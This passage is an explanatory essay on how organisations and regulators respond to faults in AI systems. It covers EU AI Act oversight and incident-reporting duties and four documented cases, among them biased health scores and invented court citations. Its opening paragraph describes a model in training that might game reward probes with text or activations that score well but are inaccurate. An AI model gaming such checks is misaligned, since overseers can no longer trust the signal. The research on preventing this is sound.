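A model rewarded for probe scores may also learn to produce activations that score well without making its claims more accurate. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the text that the model in training had written. The model in training could then raise its score only by changing the text. Hallucinations fell during training, so the safeguard apparently worked for the 360 steps they ran. They acknowledge that with more training, the model might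 still find wording that scores well but is inaccurate. A developer who trains for longer would need to keep checking samples of the text against sources.

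## What organisations and regulators do after a fault is found

Retraining a model does not help the people already affected by its errors. Retraining also takes time, and meanwhile the organisation using the model has to decide whether to keep it running. The person who notices a fault can often only reject the one output in front of them.

### The decisions and who can make them

Suppose a radiologist sees that a hospital's model has reported pneumonia in a clear X-ray with a marker in the corner. The table shows the decisions that follow.

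| Decision | Who can usually make it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Override the output | The radiologist | What the X-ray shows |
| Look for other affected cases | The hospital's managers | What the model reported in the past, and on which X-rays |
| Restrict or suspend the model | The hospital for its own use, the developer or a regulator for all users | How often the fault occurs, how much harm it does, and how well staff would manage without the model |
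| Correct the model | The developer | The training data, the model's parameters and examples of the fault |
| Tell those affected | The hospital | Whose treatment depended on a faulty output |
| Test before restarting | The developer and the hospital together | How the corrected model does on new cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer |

The people who have information about a fault are often not the ones with the authority to act on it. The developer can examine the training data, which the hospital usually can't see, but only the hospital knows the patients. The radiologist who saw the fault may have no power to suspend the system, and if they override the output without recording why, nobody else can act on the fault.

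Looking for other cases is hard because a shortcut can cause both false alarms and missed cases. A model that treats the marker as a sign of pneumonia may also miss pneumonia in patients whose X-rays have no marker. Suppose the hospital has used the model on 12,000 X-rays, 360 of them with the marker. Radiologists could reread all 360, but they might have time for only a random sample of 300 of the others. If they found six missed cases in that sample (2%), the hospital should expect about 230 among the 11,640 X-rays without the marker. Because the sample is small, the true number could be from about 90 to 500.

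Restricting the model is enough if staff can recognise the risky cases in advance. The hospital could send every X-ray with a marker straight to a radiologist, but the model would still miss cases in X-rays without a marker. Suspending the model stops both kinds of error, but other patients lose any benefit it brings.

A short test before restarting the model can miss remaining faults. If the corrected model makes no mistakes on 60 new X-rays of healthy lungs with the marker, its true error rate on such X-rays could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 X-rays without a mistake. The hospital would also need to test other groups of patients, in case the correction has led the model to use a different shortcut.

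### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides these decisions between the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The duties below apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and those built into products such as medical devices. Article 14 covers human oversight, Article 20 the provider's corrective action, Article 26 the deployer's duties and Article 73 reports of serious incidents.

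#### Overriding and suspending

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

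Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor without undue delay. A bank therefore cannot wait for the provider to confirm a suspected fault before it stops using a credit model.

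The deployer must also keep any system logs it controls for an appropriate period of at least six months. A hospital or bank would search these logs for other affected cases. If a deployer keeps them for only six months and a fault is found after two years, it may be unable to identify most of the people affected.

#### Correcting the system

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply with the Act must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must inform the authorities and investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem.

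One wrong answer does not necessarily trigger this duty, because a system can comply with the Act and still make mistakes. The case for applying the duty is much stronger when a shortcut makes a recruitment model reject qualified women. Bringing a system into compliance implies some testing, but none of the four articles sets a test that a corrected system must pass before a deployer uses it again.

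Deployers must tell people that they are subject to certain high-risk systems, including those that help make hiring or credit decisions. However, the four articles do not require anyone to tell a rejected applicant that the system was later found to be faulty, although other laws might.

#### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident is a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must report it to the national authorities as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The report is due at the latest 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, or ten days if someone has died, and two days for disruption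 of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline.

The provider must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Retraining changes the parameters that investigators would want to examine, so a provider that wants to correct a model quickly should notify the authorities first and keep an exact copy of the faulty version.

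For medical devices, Article 73 limits these reports to breaches of fundamental rights. Device law has its own system for reporting injuries, so a false pneumonia diagnosis that harmed a patient would normally be reported there.

The European Commission was due to publish guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. It released a draft for comment on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists aims that include giving authorities early warning of harmful patterns and making providers accountable. According to the law firm Freshfields, a deployer that gets no answer from the provider within 24 hours takes over the provider's reporting duties.

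This system works best for faults that cause a visible event. The law firm A&O Shearman gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of a reportable incident, but such a pattern shows up only when someone compares approval rates across many applicants. Since the deployer monitors the AI system based on the provider's instructions, a bank might make that comparison only if the instructions call for it.

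### When the duties apply

Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14, 20 and 26 now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement
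- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates, as does The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, a legal briefing from November 2026. According to the briefing, the dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies should not count on a further delay.

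The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists incident reporting as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of high-risk AI covered by Section A of Annex I. The requirement's practical effect before the later dates is doubtful because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The Act also covers a high-risk system already on the market before its new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission's timeline does not list incident reporting among the rules that authorities began to enforce in August 2026.

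The exemption for older systems could discourage repairs. If a company finds a shortcut in an older recruitment model, a thorough redesign might bring the model under the Act, while a small patch might not. The incentive to avoid a redesign is weaker for systems intended for public authorities, because their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 anyway.

### Four documented cases

The following cases differ in who found the fault and in whether anyone tested the remedy.

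| Case | Who found the fault | By what check | Response | Test of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health-risk algorithm | Outside researchers | Comparing risk scores with patients' illnesses | The developer worked with the researchers on a different prediction target | Yes, on existing patient records |
| Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model | The city | Bias tests and a live pilot | The city adjusted the training data, then abandoned the model | Yes, and the remedy failed |
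| Apple's news summaries | Readers and news organisations | Comparing summaries with the original stories | Apple suspended the summaries, then restored them with a warning | None published |
| Invented court citations | Opposing lawyers and judges | Looking up the cited cases | Courts fined or reprimanded lawyers | No systematic test |

#### A wrong target in US health care

The health-risk algorithm helped hospitals choose patients for a programme of extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that it used patients' predicted costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. They therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get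 the same risk score.

The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs well. An attribution map might have looked reasonable, because past medical bills help predict future ones. The fault was that the developer had trained the model to predict costs, and the researchers could detect it only because they had separate data on patients' health. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

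The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. A version that predicted both health and cost reduced the measured bias by 84%. This is good evidence that the new scores were fairer, but it does not show whether patients received better care.

#### A pilot that ended the project in Amsterdam

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the city's project to build a model that would select welfare applications for investigation. The city's early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged migrants too often. The model's developers gave some training examples more weight, which reduced the disparity on past data.

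In a live pilot in 2023, the model was biased in a different direction, wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city ended the project. If the city had tested the model only on past data, the repair would have looked successful.

#### Suspension without a published test at Apple

In December 2024, an Apple feature that summarised phone notifications falsely reported, under the BBC's name, that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained. Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly, then suspended them for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. It restored them later that year with a warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning.

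Suspending the summaries was a simple decision because Apple controlled the software on every iPhone and readers could still see the original headlines. The warning leaves checking to readers and doesn't show that the summaries had become more accurate.

#### Sanctions for invented citations

In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The other side's lawyers could not find the decisions. One of the lawyers behind the brief had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had wrongly answered that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the false decisions.

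Sanctions have not stopped people from submitting hallucinated material to courts. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about such material had passed 1,000 cases by spring 2026. That total does not give an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings people write with AI, and courts may now be more alert to the problem. In February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, a US federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief with fabricated material and criticised her for not being forthcoming about it.

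Courts usually punish the person who signed the document. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales also said that guidance to lawyers was not enough, and called for practical measures from leaders of the profession, such as heads of chambers and managing partners. These leaders can require a citation check before every filing, which penalties for individuals do not ensure.

### Does required review protect people or shift the blame?

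None of these four faults came to light because an assigned reviewer rejected an output. The cases are not a fair sample, because a reviewer who quietly corrects an error leaves no public record. But the health-risk algorithm did have human review, since it referred many patients to their doctors, who could consider them for the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias.

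Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that this kind of failure is to be expected. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He thinks such policies can make matters worse, because having a reviewer makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and lets the agency and the developer blame the reviewer if the algorithm harms someone.

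Madeleine Clare Elish had described the same shift of blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

The lawyers in the citation cases could have looked up each case in minutes, and nobody forced them to file the brief. A doctor who receives only a risk score, by contrast, cannot tell from it that the algorithm predicts cost. It is reasonable to hold reviewers responsible when they have the information and authority to catch a fault, but a formal right to override the system does not guarantee that they have both.

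Defenders of oversight can accept much of Green's evidence and still try to improve review. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer needs enough power over the system, access to relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will also fail. His principles include collective decisions, limited terms of office and review by courts.

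The AI Act partly meets these conditions by requiring that reviewers have competence, authority and support. It also makes it hard for companies to avoid regulation by adding a reviewer. According to The Legal 500, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement in a decision does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk.

The Act deals less well with the causes of poor review. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how unevenly it divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases overseers handle in an hour and what happens to those who object too often. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can more easily check whether staff attended a course than whether they resist bad advice. An interviewee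 in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat oversight as a panacea.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject it. Amsterdam came close to this when it ran a pilot, compared the model with caseworkers and stopped because the results were poor. However, the city mainly tested whether the model worked rather than whether reviewers could correct it.

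An agency could answer the second question by comparing final decisions with the model's original outputs, since reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct. Even then, review might be worthwhile if the corrected errors would have left families without income and the new ones only caused short delays, so the agency would have to say in advance which errors matter most.

Such trials are expensive, and their results may no longer hold once the workload rises or the developer updates the model. A demanding standard of proof could also delay a system that would do better than existing staff. This delay matters less where the existing process works tolerably well, because people lose little while the agency gathers evidence.

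Besides accuracy, another reason to involve a person in a decision is to give those affected a chance to be heard. Someone refused a benefit may want to explain circumstances that no form recorded, and may have a claim to be heard even if this rarely changes the decision. An appeal to an official with the time and power to reconsider the case could meet that need better than a review by someone who approves hundreds of outputs a day.
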